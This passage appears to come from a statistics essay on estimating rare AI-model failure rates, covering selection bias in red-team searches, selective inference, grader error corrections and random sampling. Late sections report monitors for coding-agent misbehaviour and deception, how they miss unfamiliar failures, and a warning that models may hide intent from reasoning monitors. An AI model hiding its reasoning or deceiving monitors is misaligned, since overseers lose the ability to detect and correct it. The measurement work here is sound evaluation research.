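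A company can calculate a minimum failure rate from complaints because it knows how many conversations its assistant held. For example, if the assistant holds ten million conversations in a month and staff confirm 40 customers' complaints as failures, the failure rate is at least 4 per million. If one affected customer in 100 complains, the rate is 400 per million, but the company can't tell from the complaints alone what fraction of affected customers complain.

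### How far the comparison with families goes

Dropping the index case, as geneticists do, removes very little of the tester's error. In the invented example from the start, suppose the tester writes 100 variations on the index case and 32 of them fail. Including the index case gives 33 failures in 101, or 32.7%. Dropping it gives 32%, which is still far above the 5% rate for the whole class. The geneticists' correction relies on a patient's siblings inheriting their genes by chance, but the tester chose what to write in every prompt.

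Suppose instead that the tester picks one failure at random from the class, notes whether it belongs to the worst tenth or to the rest, and draws new conversations at random from the same part rather than writing them. The worst tenth produces 32 of the class's 50 expected failures, so the starting failure comes from there 64% of the time. The new conversations fail at an average rate of 0.64 × 32% + 0.36 × 2%, or about 21%. That is about four times the class rate, even with the index case left out. Weinberg's method doesn't have this problem because every couple in his calculation has the same 1/4 risk, whereas failure rates differ widely between prompts.

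Following a chain of cases increases the overestimate. If the tester picks one of the new failures at random and repeats the procedure from there, that failure has a 97% chance of lying in the worst tenth, and the expected rate rises to 31%. The tester should count each failure that starts a new round in the round that found it, and leave it out of the new one. But this can't bring the rate back down to 5%, because each round moves the search further into the part of the class that fails most.

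Another output from the same prompt is the closest equivalent to a sibling, since chance decides how it turns out, but it gives a fair estimate of the failure rate for that prompt only. The other conversations of a user who encountered a failure are also somewhat like siblings, because they exist whether or not anyone investigates. Their failure rate describes users who are likely to encounter failures, and a tester can adjust it to describe all users only if they know how likely each user was to enter the study. For this reason, some designs discussed below follow links between cases with known probabilities.

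Motulsky advised geneticists to describe how each family came to their attention and to mark the probands in the published data. A tester can do the same, without any mathematics, by recording which failures started the inquiry, which were found by following up another failure, and which came from a sample drawn without regard to those failures.

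## Can the rate be corrected using the data the search produced?

After a search, a tester may have only the search records: the prompts, the number of times each one failed, and the few that looked bad enough to report. Statisticians have methods, called selective inference, for cases where the same data are used to choose a question and to answer it. These methods can remove the winner's curse, the part of the error that comes from chance, but they can't turn a set of prompts assembled by a search into a sample of ordinary use.

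A confidence interval that ignores the selection can be far less reliable than its stated level. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) simulated picking the highest of many noisy measurements when all the options were equally good. An ordinary 90% interval around the winner's score contained the winner's true value in less than 1% of the simulated datasets. When one option was far better than the others, the interval contained the true value 89% of the time, because that option would have won regardless of the noise.

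### Allowing for a threshold

Suppose a tester runs many prompts 20 times each and reports a prompt only if it fails at least four times. A reader learns of one prompt that failed six times. The usual estimate of its failure probability is 6/20, or 30%, because that value of *p* makes six failures in 20 more likely than any other value does. But the reader would never have heard of the prompt if it had failed three times. The relevant probability is therefore the chance of six failures among prompts that fail at least four times:

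P(6 failures, given at least 4) = P(6 failures) / P(at least 4 failures).

The corrected estimate is the *p* that makes this ratio largest, which is also the *p* at which reported prompts would average six failures. If every prompt failed 27% of the time, the ones with at least four failures would average 6.0, so six failures give an estimate of 27%. At 18%, the average would be 5.0, so five failures give an estimate of 18%. The table also includes exact 95% intervals, calculated from the binomial probabilities.

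| Failures in 20 | Usual estimate | Usual interval | Corrected estimate | Corrected interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 6–44% | 0% | 0–42% |
| 5 | 25% | 9–49% | 18% | 1–49% |
| 6 | 30% | 12–54% | 27% | 5–54% |
| 8 | 40% | 19–64% | 40% | 17–64% |

A prompt reported with four failures gets an estimate of zero because reported prompts average more than four failures at any *p* above zero. The true probability can't be zero, since the prompt did fail. The estimate means that the fit to the report keeps improving as *p* gets closer to zero.

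A result at the threshold gives little information about *p* because many different values of *p* make it likely. Among reported prompts with a 1% failure probability, 97% have exactly four failures. The share is still 84% when the probability is 5%, and 68% when it is 10%. Without selection, four failures in 20 would favour a failure probability of 10% over 1% by a factor of about 2,200, but with selection they slightly favour 1%.

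The average of the corrected estimates is closer to the true failure probability than any single estimate is. If the true probability is 5%, the measured rate for reported prompts averages 21%, and the corrected estimates average about 3%. But 84% of the corrected estimates are zero and the rest are at least 18%, so none is close to 5%.

Selecting prompts by their outputs reduces the information those outputs provide about the failure rate. By the usual measure, Fisher information, the 20 outputs of a reported prompt provide as much information as about 15 fresh ones if the prompt's failure probability is 30%, but only as much as about four if it is 5%.

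### Splitting the data

A tester can avoid the calculation by dividing the data before looking at them. For example, the tester can use the first ten outputs of each prompt to choose which prompts to report, and the last ten to measure their failure rates. The reason for choosing a prompt doesn't matter, because the choice can't affect the last ten outputs. Neufeld and colleagues say a main advantage of data splitting is that the tester can improvise the exploration and then use ordinary intervals.

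The tester has to split the outputs before choosing prompts. If a prompt was chosen because six of its 20 outputs failed, a random half of those outputs will contain three failures on average, which is still 30%. Outputs can't be split when a prompt ran only once, so for searches like AutoElicit's, where each success comes from a single run, the tester needs new runs.

The held-out data also measure different things depending on whether the tester splits outputs or conversations. Holding out some outputs gives the failure rate of the chosen prompts. To measure the failure rate for a class of inputs, the tester has to find the class in one group of conversations and count failures in another, which may contain few members of the class or none. In the earlier travel company example, only 25 of 2,000 refund requests concerned ferries, so half the sample would contain about 12.

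Splitting makes the search less sensitive, because the choice is based on fewer outputs, and it widens the final interval. Three failures in ten held-out outputs give an interval from 7% to 65%, compared with 5% to 54% for the corrected interval based on all 20.

Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014) showed in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* how to recover some of the lost information. Their principle is that "the answer must be valid, given that the question was asked". The tester therefore has to set aside only the information used to choose the question, and can use the rest of the information in the selection data to help answer it. They call this method data carving.

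Suppose a prompt qualifies if at least three of its first ten outputs fail, and one prompt has exactly three failures in its first ten outputs and three more in its next ten. Splitting uses only the second ten and estimates a failure probability of 30%. Carving uses all 20 but accounts for the requirement that the first ten contain at least three failures, which gives about 24%. This estimate is lower because the prompt only just qualified. If the true failure probability is 24%, the first ten outputs provide about as much information as four new ones, so carving has the equivalent of 14 new outputs, compared with ten for splitting.

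According to *Multicarving for high-dimensional post-selection inference* (2020), Fithian, Sun and Taylor also proved that tests which discard all the selection data are inadmissible, meaning that some other test is never worse and sometimes better. Splitting is much easier in practice, because carving needs a new calculation for each selection rule and, as Neufeld and colleagues note, software for it is not readily available.

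### Intervals that hold for any choice

Another approach is to make every interval wide enough that the tester's choice doesn't matter. Berk, Brown and colleagues (2013) developed it in *Valid post-selection inference* for regression, where researchers often try many combinations of variables and report the one they like. Their intervals cover all the combinations at once, so they remain valid even if the researcher chose informally or after seeing the results.

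The simplest correction is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted 5% error by the number of prompts. With 200 prompts, each gets a 99.975% interval. There is at least a 95% probability that all 200 intervals contain their prompts' true failure rates, so the same guarantee covers whichever prompt the tester reports. If that prompt produced six failures in 20 outputs, its interval runs from 4% to 72%. The tester needs to know only how many prompts there were, including the discarded ones. The correction holds even if the tester wrote later prompts in response to earlier results, as long as each prompt gets a fixed number of outputs and the tester limits the total number of prompts in advance.

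A correction for the number of candidate classes is much harder to apply when the tester describes the classes after seeing the failures. The count then has to include every description that might have caught the tester's attention, such as ferries, late-night messages or customers who write in capitals, and nobody can list them all.

Simultaneous intervals can also fail when the search picks the wrong option. Neufeld and colleagues simulated a contest in which one option was four standard deviations better than the rest, which were all equal. The Bonferroni version of a 90% interval contained the winner's true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when an inferior option won by luck. In those cases, the ordinary interval never contained it. A tester who picked the wrong prompt would therefore also be more likely to have an interval that missed that prompt's true failure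 rate.

### Inference on winners

If a tester reports only the worst of 200 prompts, the threshold for being reported depends on how many times the runner-up failed. Take a prompt that failed six times, and assume the tester reports nothing if there is a tie for worst. If the runner-up failed three times, the corrected estimate is 27%, as in the table. If the runner-up failed five times, six is the lowest count that could have been reported, and the corrected estimate is zero.

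Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2024) studied this problem in *Inference on winners*, where the candidates were policy programmes compared in a trial. Their conditional method treats the winner's score as a draw from a normal distribution cut off below the runner-up's score. The resulting confidence interval is close to the ordinary one when the winner is far ahead, but it can be extremely wide when the lead is narrow. Neufeld and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that intervals of this kind are infinitely wide on average.

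Andrews and his co-authors therefore proposed a hybrid. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* (2024) describes a version with two steps. The researcher first uses a small part of the permitted error to set simultaneous limits on the true values of all the candidates, then does the conditional calculation assuming those limits hold. Under that assumption, every true value is fairly close to its measured one, which prevents the final interval from becoming enormous.

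The original hybrid assumes normally distributed measurements whose variances and correlations the researcher knows or can estimate, as Zrnic and Fithian (2024) note in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*. A count of four failures in 20 fits that assumption poorly. *Selective inference is easier with p-values* extends the hybrid to a broader family of distributions that includes binomial counts.

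The hybrid also gives a weaker guarantee. *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) notes that the hybrid's coverage is only unconditional, meaning that a 95% interval is right in 95% of all searches, but not necessarily in 95% of the searches that pick a particular prompt, as a conditional guarantee would require. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (2026) emphasizes that conditional guarantees are strictly stronger. Neufeld and colleagues also prefer them, but accept that they can be so strict that almost nothing can be learned from the data. An unconditional guarantee may suit a company that reports hundreds of failures a year from a routine search, but someone judging a single publicized failure has more reason to want a conditional one.

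### Returning to the same held-out data

If the tester checks a suspected pattern against held-out data, revises the description and checks again on the same data, those data become part of the search and are no longer a fresh test.

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to check results against the same held-out set repeatedly. An analyst can explore a training set freely but can reach the held-out set only through a program called Thresholdout. For each question, such as how frequent a pattern is, the program calculates the answer on both sets. If the two answers roughly agree, it returns the training answer. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the held-out answer with some random noise and deducts one unit from a budget. For example, if a pattern's frequency is 6% in the training set and 1% in the held-out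 set, the analyst might receive 1.2%. The program stops answering when the budget runs out.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that reveal little about any individual record. Here the noise prevents the analyst from learning the peculiarities of the held-out set and fitting later questions to them.

*The Generic Holdout* (2018) notes that the number of bad hypotheses the program can protect against grows only with the square of the held-out set's size, so ten times as many records allow about a hundred times as many hypotheses. For rare failures, the threshold and the noise are a bigger problem. With a threshold of one percentage point, the program would treat frequencies of 0.7% and 0.03% as matching and return the training answer. A finer threshold needs a much larger held-out set.

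### Groups found in the same data

Some testers use a clustering program to group conversations by content. The program will find groups even in random noise, and those groups will differ on the features it used to separate them. In simulations by Neufeld and colleagues where no real groups existed, ordinary 90% intervals for the difference between two such groups contained the true difference only 37% of the time.

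Splitting the data in the usual way doesn't solve this problem. If the tester finds the groups in one half, the conversations in the other half still have to be assigned to them, and the assignment uses the same features that the tester wants to compare. *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering* (Gao, Bien and Witten, 2020) instead presents a test that accounts for the clustering. *Selective inference for k-means clustering* (2022) extends the test to k-means and explains how it works. The test calculates how often a difference this large would arise if the two groups had the same true average, considering only datasets that would have produced the same clusters. The original test is exact if the researcher knows the amount of noise in the data.

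For model failures, the test shows whether two groups of conversations really differ in content, not how often the model fails in either. Failure rates can be simpler to compare if the program grouped the conversations by the users' opening messages alone. The failures then didn't affect the grouping, so each group's rate is a fair estimate for the conversations sampled from it. But if the tester reports only the group with the highest rate, that rate tends to be too high because of the winner's curse.

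### SIREN

The methods above were mostly designed for general statistical problems. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang and colleagues present SIREN, a method that applies similar ideas when developers search for the best prompt on a benchmark.

The search ends with a shortlist of prompts, which the developer freezes. SIREN then takes a pool of benchmark questions that the search never used and splits it at random into two halves. It uses the scores on one half to set a weight for each prompt, with higher weights for better scores, and then takes the weighted average of the prompts' scores on the other half. SIREN repeats this with ten different splits and averages the results.

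To calculate a confidence interval, SIREN estimates how much each question contributed to the final figure through its measured scores and its effect on the weights. It then multiplies these contributions by random numbers, and repeats this with new random numbers, usually 2,000 times, to estimate how much the figure would vary with a different set of questions. This is a form of bootstrap, a way of estimating uncertainty by reusing the sample, and it doesn't require running the search again. In simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value between 93.9% and 95.9% of the time.

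The weights change gradually because choosing only the top prompt in each split can reduce coverage. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, that approach lowered coverage to 89.8% when the two best prompts were close in quality, because a small change in the scores could switch the winner and the bootstrap did not capture this source of variation.

They measured the winner's curse by simulating prompts that were all equally good, with a true score of about 59.6%, on 500 questions.

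| Prompts tried | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 2.3 points |
| 10 | 3.1 points |
| 20 | 3.7 points |
| 50 | 4.0 points |

SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points. When one developer tried 50 prompts and another tried three, the first developer's best score was higher in 94% of the simulations, although neither had a better system. In a related simulation with 50 equally good prompts, the ordinary 95% interval around the best score contained the true score only 49% of the time, and every interval that missed was too high.

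The experiments on real models are harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues tuned prompts for 11 open models on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice benchmark, using two search methods and four search budgets (176 combinations in all). The best prompt's score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the reference value, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points in either direction.

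Most of that gap comes from the choice of reference value, not the winner's curse. The reference is the performance of SIREN's weighted mixture of prompts, and the weights are nearly equal. With the settings in these experiments, a prompt that scores 40% gets a weight of 52.5%, against 47.5% for one that scores 30%. The reference is therefore close to the average of the shortlist, and the best prompt should beat it even on fresh questions. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data performance of the rule it follows, the best score was only 0.22 points too high on average, and SIREN's typical error was 0.24 points. Both were right in 165 of 176 cases about whether tuning had improved on the default prompt.

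The winner's curse was probably small here because each shortlist had only six or ten prompts and each prompt was tested on more than 1,100 questions. Splitting the questions once into two halves, one for choosing a prompt and one for measuring it, did worse than no correction, with a typical error of 1.28 points. The split removed the bias from reusing the data but left fewer questions to measure with. A correction is therefore worth making only when the search is large compared with the amount of data on each candidate, as when a tester runs hundreds of prompts 20 times each.

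A tester can work in the same order as SIREN: finish the search, freeze the list of suspected prompts or classes, and then measure them on data the search never used. The simulations also show why a failure report should state how many candidates the tester tried. Two teams testing the same model could report different worst cases only because one searched longer.

The weighted average is less useful to a tester, who usually wants to know the failure rate of each suspected class, than to a developer, who can deploy a random mixture of good prompts. The bootstrap also needs enough data for averages to follow a normal distribution, and a pool with two or three failures doesn't have enough. An error of a few percentage points changes a benchmark score of 60% only slightly, but it would be hundreds of times as large as a failure rate of 0.01%.

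### Selection rules that nobody wrote down

The corrected estimates in the first example depend on knowing that the tester's threshold was four. If the tester would also have reported a prompt with three failures, four failures in 20 give an estimate of about 15% instead of zero. If the tester had chosen this prompt in advance and would have reported any result, the estimate is 20%. The outputs are the same in each case, so no one can tell from them alone which estimate is right.

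A tester can often write down the rules an automated search follows, although calculating the correction may be difficult, but people rarely search by such rules. A red teamer may report two failures in 20 because one output was shocking, ignore five failures that look like a known problem, and follow up a refusal because its wording seemed odd. Neufeld and colleagues say that a question chosen through improvised, unrecorded exploration is unlikely to suit conditional inference. Simultaneous intervals require a list of the candidates but not the tester's reasons for choosing among them, and only splitting the data works without either.

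SIREN avoids the problem by starting after the search has ended. Its guarantees apply to the frozen shortlist, and Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work.

Knowing the rule perfectly isn't enough to turn the rate on an assembled set into a prevalence. The 32% in the invented example isn't inflated by the winner's curse, so a correction for chance should leave it unchanged. A tester who knows each input's chance of entering the search can weight the results, as discussed below, but no correction can recover failures on inputs the search couldn't have reached.

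### The price of fresh data

For a single prompt, sampling new outputs usually takes less work than correcting the original estimate. The tester doesn't need to know the threshold, the number of discarded prompts or why this prompt was chosen. Suppose a prompt that failed four times in 20 has a true failure probability of 5%. The corrected interval runs from 0% to 42%. Another 20 outputs would contain one failure on average, and one failure in 20 gives an interval from 0.1% to 25%. With 200 new outputs and ten failures, the interval is about 2.4% to 9%.

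Estimating the rate for a class or for the whole target population also requires new inputs, which may take a lot of resources. Selective inference cannot replace them, because it corrects only the figures for inputs that the search tried.

Correction makes more sense when new outputs are impossible to get, or very slow or expensive. The company may have withdrawn the model, a run may take an agent several hours, or each output may need an expert's judgment. The tester can then report a corrected interval along with the selection rule it assumes. A tester who expects to lose access to a model can set aside part of the data before the search begins, and record every candidate, the number of outputs sampled for it, and the result that would have led to a report.

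## How much does an imperfect grader distort the rate of a rare failure?

Even when a tester draws conversations at random and freezes the case definition, a grader still has to apply it, and graders make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of true failures that the grader flags. The false-positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it flags by mistake. If failures have prevalence π, then

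flagged rate = sensitivity × π + false-positive rate × (1 − π).

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and apply it to the invented example from the start:

| Outputs graded | True failure rate | Flagged rate | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assembled set | 32% | 28.9% | 99.8% |
| The whole class | 5% | 4.6% | 98% |
| Ordinary use | 0.006% | 0.105% | 5% |

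On the assembled set, the grader understates the failure rate by about a tenth. In ordinary use, it flags about 105 outputs per 100,000, of which 5.4 are failures and 100 are false alarms, so the flagged rate is almost 18 times the prevalence. If a new version of the model failed half as often, the flagged rate would fall only from 105 to 103 per 100,000.

A worse grader also distorts the rate on an assembled set. The group of models that grades *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, a true failure rate of 32% would be measured as about 53%, and a model that never failed would appear to fail 38% of the time. The benchmark's documentation warns against treating its absolute rates as precise.

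### False alarms in a school product

MagicSchool, a company that sells AI tools to schools, uses model graders to look for 21 kinds of failure, such as mishandling a student in crisis. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes what happened as real failures became rare. Over six months, the graders flagged 140,000 of 2.5 million evaluations, and a second model did not confirm 94% of the flags. On a test set of 2,482 invented cases, only 24 of 4,002 flags (0.6%) were correct.

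The company rewrote the grading rules to cover only clear failures, chose a model for each grader, and for most graders required several runs of that model to agree. The graders then raised 88 flags on the same cases, and 43 (49%) were real. The improvement may be smaller on new cases, because the company had used these cases to choose the settings. The two checks also differed, because fixed rules had dismissed some of the earlier flags.

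Requiring agreement can also make graders miss real failures. If three runs erred independently, requiring all three to agree would cut the false-positive rate from 0.1% to one in a billion and sensitivity from 90% to 73%. Runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so both changes are smaller. Rohlfs and colleagues checked for missed failures with 570 invented severe cases, and the new graders caught all of them. They caution that this isn't an estimate of sensitivity to real failures, which may be milder or less clear.

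### Validating a grader on found failures

Suppose a tester runs the grader on 200 failures found by search, and it flags 180. This gives a sensitivity of 90% for failures of that kind, but no information about the false-positive rate. Also running it on 1,000 acceptable outputs doesn't help much. Even if the grader flags none of them, the upper limit on the false-positive rate, by the rule of three, is still 0.3%, or 300 false alarms per 100,000 outputs. Lowering that limit to the prevalence of 6 per 100,000 takes 50,000 acceptable outputs without a false alarm.

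The grader's 90% sensitivity may not hold in ordinary use either, because the failures found by the search resemble the index case. If the search used the same grader to recognise failures, the collection contains only failures the grader flagged, so the grader's measured sensitivity will be close to 100% even if it misses many failures elsewhere.

OpenAI tested how well a monitor for coding agents rates unfamiliar failures. The monitor scores misbehaviour from 0 to 4, and it produced the 0.01% rate of serious flags for GPT-5.5 mentioned earlier. On 21 real transcripts that staff had labelled as severity 3, it gave a rating of 3 or higher in 97.6% of attempts. OpenAI then removed the relevant category from the monitor's instructions, to simulate a kind of misbehaviour nobody had anticipated. The monitor still rated 95% of severity-3 cases at 2 or higher, but fewer than half at 3 or higher.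 Human reviewers mainly read transcripts rated 3 or 4, so they could miss most failures of a new kind.

Precision, the share of flags that mark real failures, also depends on how common failures are in the validation set. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of monitors that predict harmful behaviour, therefore reports precision at an assumed prevalence of 8%. At that prevalence, about 99% of the example grader's flags would be correct, compared with 5% in ordinary use.

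The GPT-5 system card reports that a monitor flagged deception in about 2.1% of GPT-5's responses to representative conversations, and that the monitor had 81% precision and 84% sensitivity on a separate internal dataset. If half of that dataset was deceptive, these figures imply a false-positive rate of about 20%. The rate can't have been that high in the representative conversations, where the monitor flagged only 2.1% of responses, so we can't assume that precision was also 81% there. Even if sensitivity was still 84%, the true rate of deception could be anywhere from near zero, if almost all the flags were false, to 2.5%, if none were.

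### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If the tester knows both error rates, solving the flagged-rate formula for π gives the correction that Rogan and Gladen published for medical screening tests in 1978:

prevalence = (flagged rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

In the example, this is (0.1054% − 0.1%) / (90% − 0.1%), or 6 per 100,000, which is correct. But the numerator is a small difference between two much larger numbers, so a small error in either one overwhelms the result. Suppose the tester estimates the false-positive rate from 10,000 acceptable outputs, of which the grader should flag ten on average:

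| False alarms in 10,000 | Corrected prevalence per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 8 | 28 |
| 10 | 6 |
| 12 | −16 |

Counts of 8 and 12 are both well within chance variation. Reducing the standard error of the false-positive rate to 1 per 100,000 would require humans to label about ten million acceptable outputs. A tester with that many human labels could count the failures directly, without the grader.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies the correction to a model that judges whether two comments on a scientific paper are similar. The model called three of 94 dissimilar pairs similar, a false-positive rate of 3.2%. When the model calls fewer than 3.2% of pairs similar, the correction gives an impossible negative prevalence, so the researchers report zero. A reported zero in these cases means only that the method couldn't detect any similar pairs.

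The correction works better for common outcomes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that accounts for uncertainty in both the grader's estimated error rates and the flagged rate. They tested it on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two models' answers. They used a model to predict these choices and corrected for its errors with human labels on a tenth of the pairs. For six models, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate between 95% and 99% of the time. But the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, which would make them useless for estimating a failure rate of 0.006%.

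Lee and colleagues also worked out when correcting for a grader's errors gives a more precise estimate than using the same number of human labels to measure the rate directly. If a grader misses 1% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of other outputs, correction is more precise only for true rates between about 1% and 99%, even with unlimited graded outputs. By the same formula, correcting the example grader is more precise only when the true rate is above about 0.14%, roughly 23 times the rate in the example. None of the seven graders they assessed on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough for correction to be more precise than human labels alone at any win rate.

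*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same relationship to test a limit on the true failure rate by converting it into a limit on the flagged rate. For the example grader, a limit of 10 failures per 100,000 becomes 109 flags per 100,000, while a model with no failures would produce 100. The tester would have to distinguish these two flagged rates without knowing the second one exactly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, using a small set with human labels, a large set without them, and constraints on the possible values. These constraints must be very tight when the failure is rare. Knowing only that the false-positive rate is between 0.05% and 0.15% would leave the example's prevalence anywhere from zero to 62 per 100,000.

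### Checking flagged and unflagged outputs

A tester can avoid estimating the false-positive rate by having people read the flags. The estimate then becomes

prevalence = *F* × *a* + (1 − *F*) × *b*,

where *F* is the flagged share, *a* is the share of checked flags that are failures, and *b* is the share of checked unflagged outputs that are failures. Both sets of checked outputs must be random samples, unless people read all of them.

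In a million ordinary outputs, the example grader flags about 1,054. People can read all of these and will find 54 failures, which puts the true rate at 5.4 per 100,000 or more. The other six failures are among the nearly 999,000 unflagged outputs. If the tester checks 2,000 of those at random, they will almost certainly find no failures, and the rule of three then gives an upper limit of 150 missed failures per 100,000. The defensible range is therefore about 5 to 155 per 100,000.

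Checking some unflagged outputs helps the tester estimate how many failures the grader missed, even though these checks nearly always find nothing. Suppose the grader's sensitivity is 10% instead of 90%. It flags about 1,006 outputs, of which six are real failures, and a tester who reads only those misses the other 54 and reports 0.6 failures per 100,000. The list of flags looks much the same at either sensitivity, so the tester can't detect the error from the list. Checking 50,000 unflagged outputs without finding a failure would put an upper limit of 6 per 100,000 on the rate of missed failures. A tester can reduce this work by checking more of the outputs that the grader scored as suspicious but didn't flag, using a design discussed below.

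### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced another way to combine a few human labels with many model labels. People label a random sample of *m* outputs, and the grader labels both that sample and a much larger set of *n* outputs from the same population. The estimate is

flagged rate in the large set + average of (human label − grader's label) in the sample,

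where a label is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The second term measures how far the grader's rate is from the human one, so the tester doesn't need to estimate sensitivity or the false-positive rate separately. The variance is approximately *F*(1 − *F*)/*n*, plus the variance of the differences between the labels divided by *m*.

In the refund example, people found 60 broad failures in 2,000 conversations. Suppose a grader flags 54 of those failures and 39 of the other 1,940 conversations, for a total of 93. It also flags 1,800 of another 40,000 refund requests, or 4.5%. The estimate is 4.5% + (60 − 93)/2,000 = 2.85%.

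A refinement called PPI++ starts instead from the failure rate that humans found in the sample. It then adds a fraction λ of the grader's flagged rate in the large set minus its flagged rate in the sample. The tester chooses λ to minimise the variance of the estimate. Here λ is about 0.55, which gives 3% + 0.55 × (4.5% − 4.65%) = 2.92%.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
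| Human labels only | 3.00% | 0.38 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.83% | 0.39 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 2.85% | 0.35 |
| PPI++ | 2.92% | 0.27 |

PPI++ is about as precise here as labelling nearly twice as many conversations by hand, while the Rogan–Gladen correction is slightly less precise than ignoring the grader. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, and that no method does better than PPI++ when each label is yes or no.

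None of this makes the estimate reliable for a rare failure. In a random sample of 2,000 ordinary outputs, people would probably find no failures, and the grader would raise about two false alarms. The estimate is 5 per 100,000 with two false alarms, 55 with one, and −45 with three. PPI++ returns zero when people find no failures, because the sample contains no evidence that the grader's flags are related to failures. The method's guarantee applies to large samples, and a sample with no failures is effectively small however many outputs it contains.

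Prediction-powered inference also requires the human-labelled outputs to be a random sample of the target population. Suppose the tester instead uses 100 failures found by search and 100 acceptable outputs. The grader misses ten of the failures and raises no false alarms, so the correction adds 10/200, or 5 percentage points, to the flagged rate of 0.1%. The resulting estimate is more than 800 times the true prevalence. Lee and colleagues prefer the Rogan–Gladen correction because it allows the validation set to have a different failure rate from the target population. But it assumes that the grader's error rates are the same in both, which is doubtful when the failures came from a search.

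### Graders that err more on one model

Two models with the same prevalence can have different flagged rates if one model's writing style causes more grading errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems with a true failure rate of 50% appear to fail 46% and 60% of the time. For rare failures, much smaller differences in the grader's error rates matter. If the example grader has a false-positive rate of 0.1% on one model and 0.15% on another, and both fail 6 times per 100,000, it flags 105 per 100,000 for the first and 155 for the second. Correcting the second figure with the grader's error rates on the first model gives 62 failures per 100,000, about ten times the true rate.

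Fiedler (2026) found in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that applying the same correction for grader error to two models can make the comparison between them worse. The paper compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen.

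| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Grader's raw labels | −12.7 | −17 to −8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49 to −19 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −64 to +53 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +6 to +24 |

The shared correction divides by sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, so it magnifies any mismatch when the grader is weak. PPI++ got the direction of the difference right, but its interval did not contain the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting the grader's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when those rates are high or differ between models.

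OpenAI has had the same problem. GPT-5.5 failed on 13.2% of the challenging hate prompts, compared with 5.7% for GPT-5.4, but OpenAI attributes the higher rate to requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. It also suspects that removing personal details from conversations caused false alarms about fabricated facts, possibly more for one model than the other.

Changing the grader can shift the measured failure rate, just as changing the model can. At MagicSchool, an update to the model behind one grader cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product hadn't become less accurate. A tester can detect such a shift by running the new grader on saved outputs that the old one has already labelled.

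### Failures visible only in the reasoning

All these corrections assume human labels are correct, but people make mistakes too. When OpenAI checked its grader for factual errors in GPT-5's answers, people agreed with it on 75% of claims. OpenAI's staff inspected the disagreements and found that the grader tended to catch more errors than the people.

People can't identify some failures from the answer alone. If a model says that it has checked a calculation, the reply may look the same whether or not it did, and only its written reasoning may reveal the lie. Williams and colleagues gave their graders the full reasoning when looking for deception and similar misbehaviour. Outside researchers usually can't see this reasoning, so the team also predicted the rates from public conversations with the reasoning hidden. These predictions were off by a factor of 3.1 on average, compared with 2.5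 with the reasoning visible, but the difference could be due to chance.

That result averages error across several kinds of misbehaviour, and hiding the reasoning may matter much more for some kinds than for others. In OpenAI's tests for GPT-5.5, monitors given the reasoning were substantially more informative than monitors given only actions and final answers.

Williams and colleagues warn that future models may reason less legibly, skip important steps or learn to hide their intent. The grader's sensitivity would then fall, so the flagged rate could fall even if the model misbehaved as often as before. People checking a random sample of the same transcripts would miss the same failures, so neither relabelling nor prediction-powered inference would reveal the drop in sensitivity.

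## How can the rate be measured on ordinary use?

The most direct way to measure how common a failure is in ordinary use is to count failures in a random sample of that use. The tester freezes the case definition, picks conversations at random from the target population, and grades them. The tester then reports the share that failed, an interval, and what the sample left out. Because every conversation has the same chance of selection, how anyone discovered the failure doesn't affect the estimate, as long as the index case isn't counted.

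The main obstacle is size. As calculated earlier, a 95% chance of seeing even one failure at a prevalence of 6 per 100,000 takes about 50,000 conversations. A useful estimate takes many more:

| Conversations sampled | Expected failures | 95% interval if that many appear (per 100,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 3 | 1.2 to 17.5 |
| 167,000 | 10 | 2.9 to 11.0 |
| 1,670,000 | 100 | 4.9 to 7.3 |

These intervals assume perfect grading, although a model grader's false alarms can easily outnumber failures this rare.

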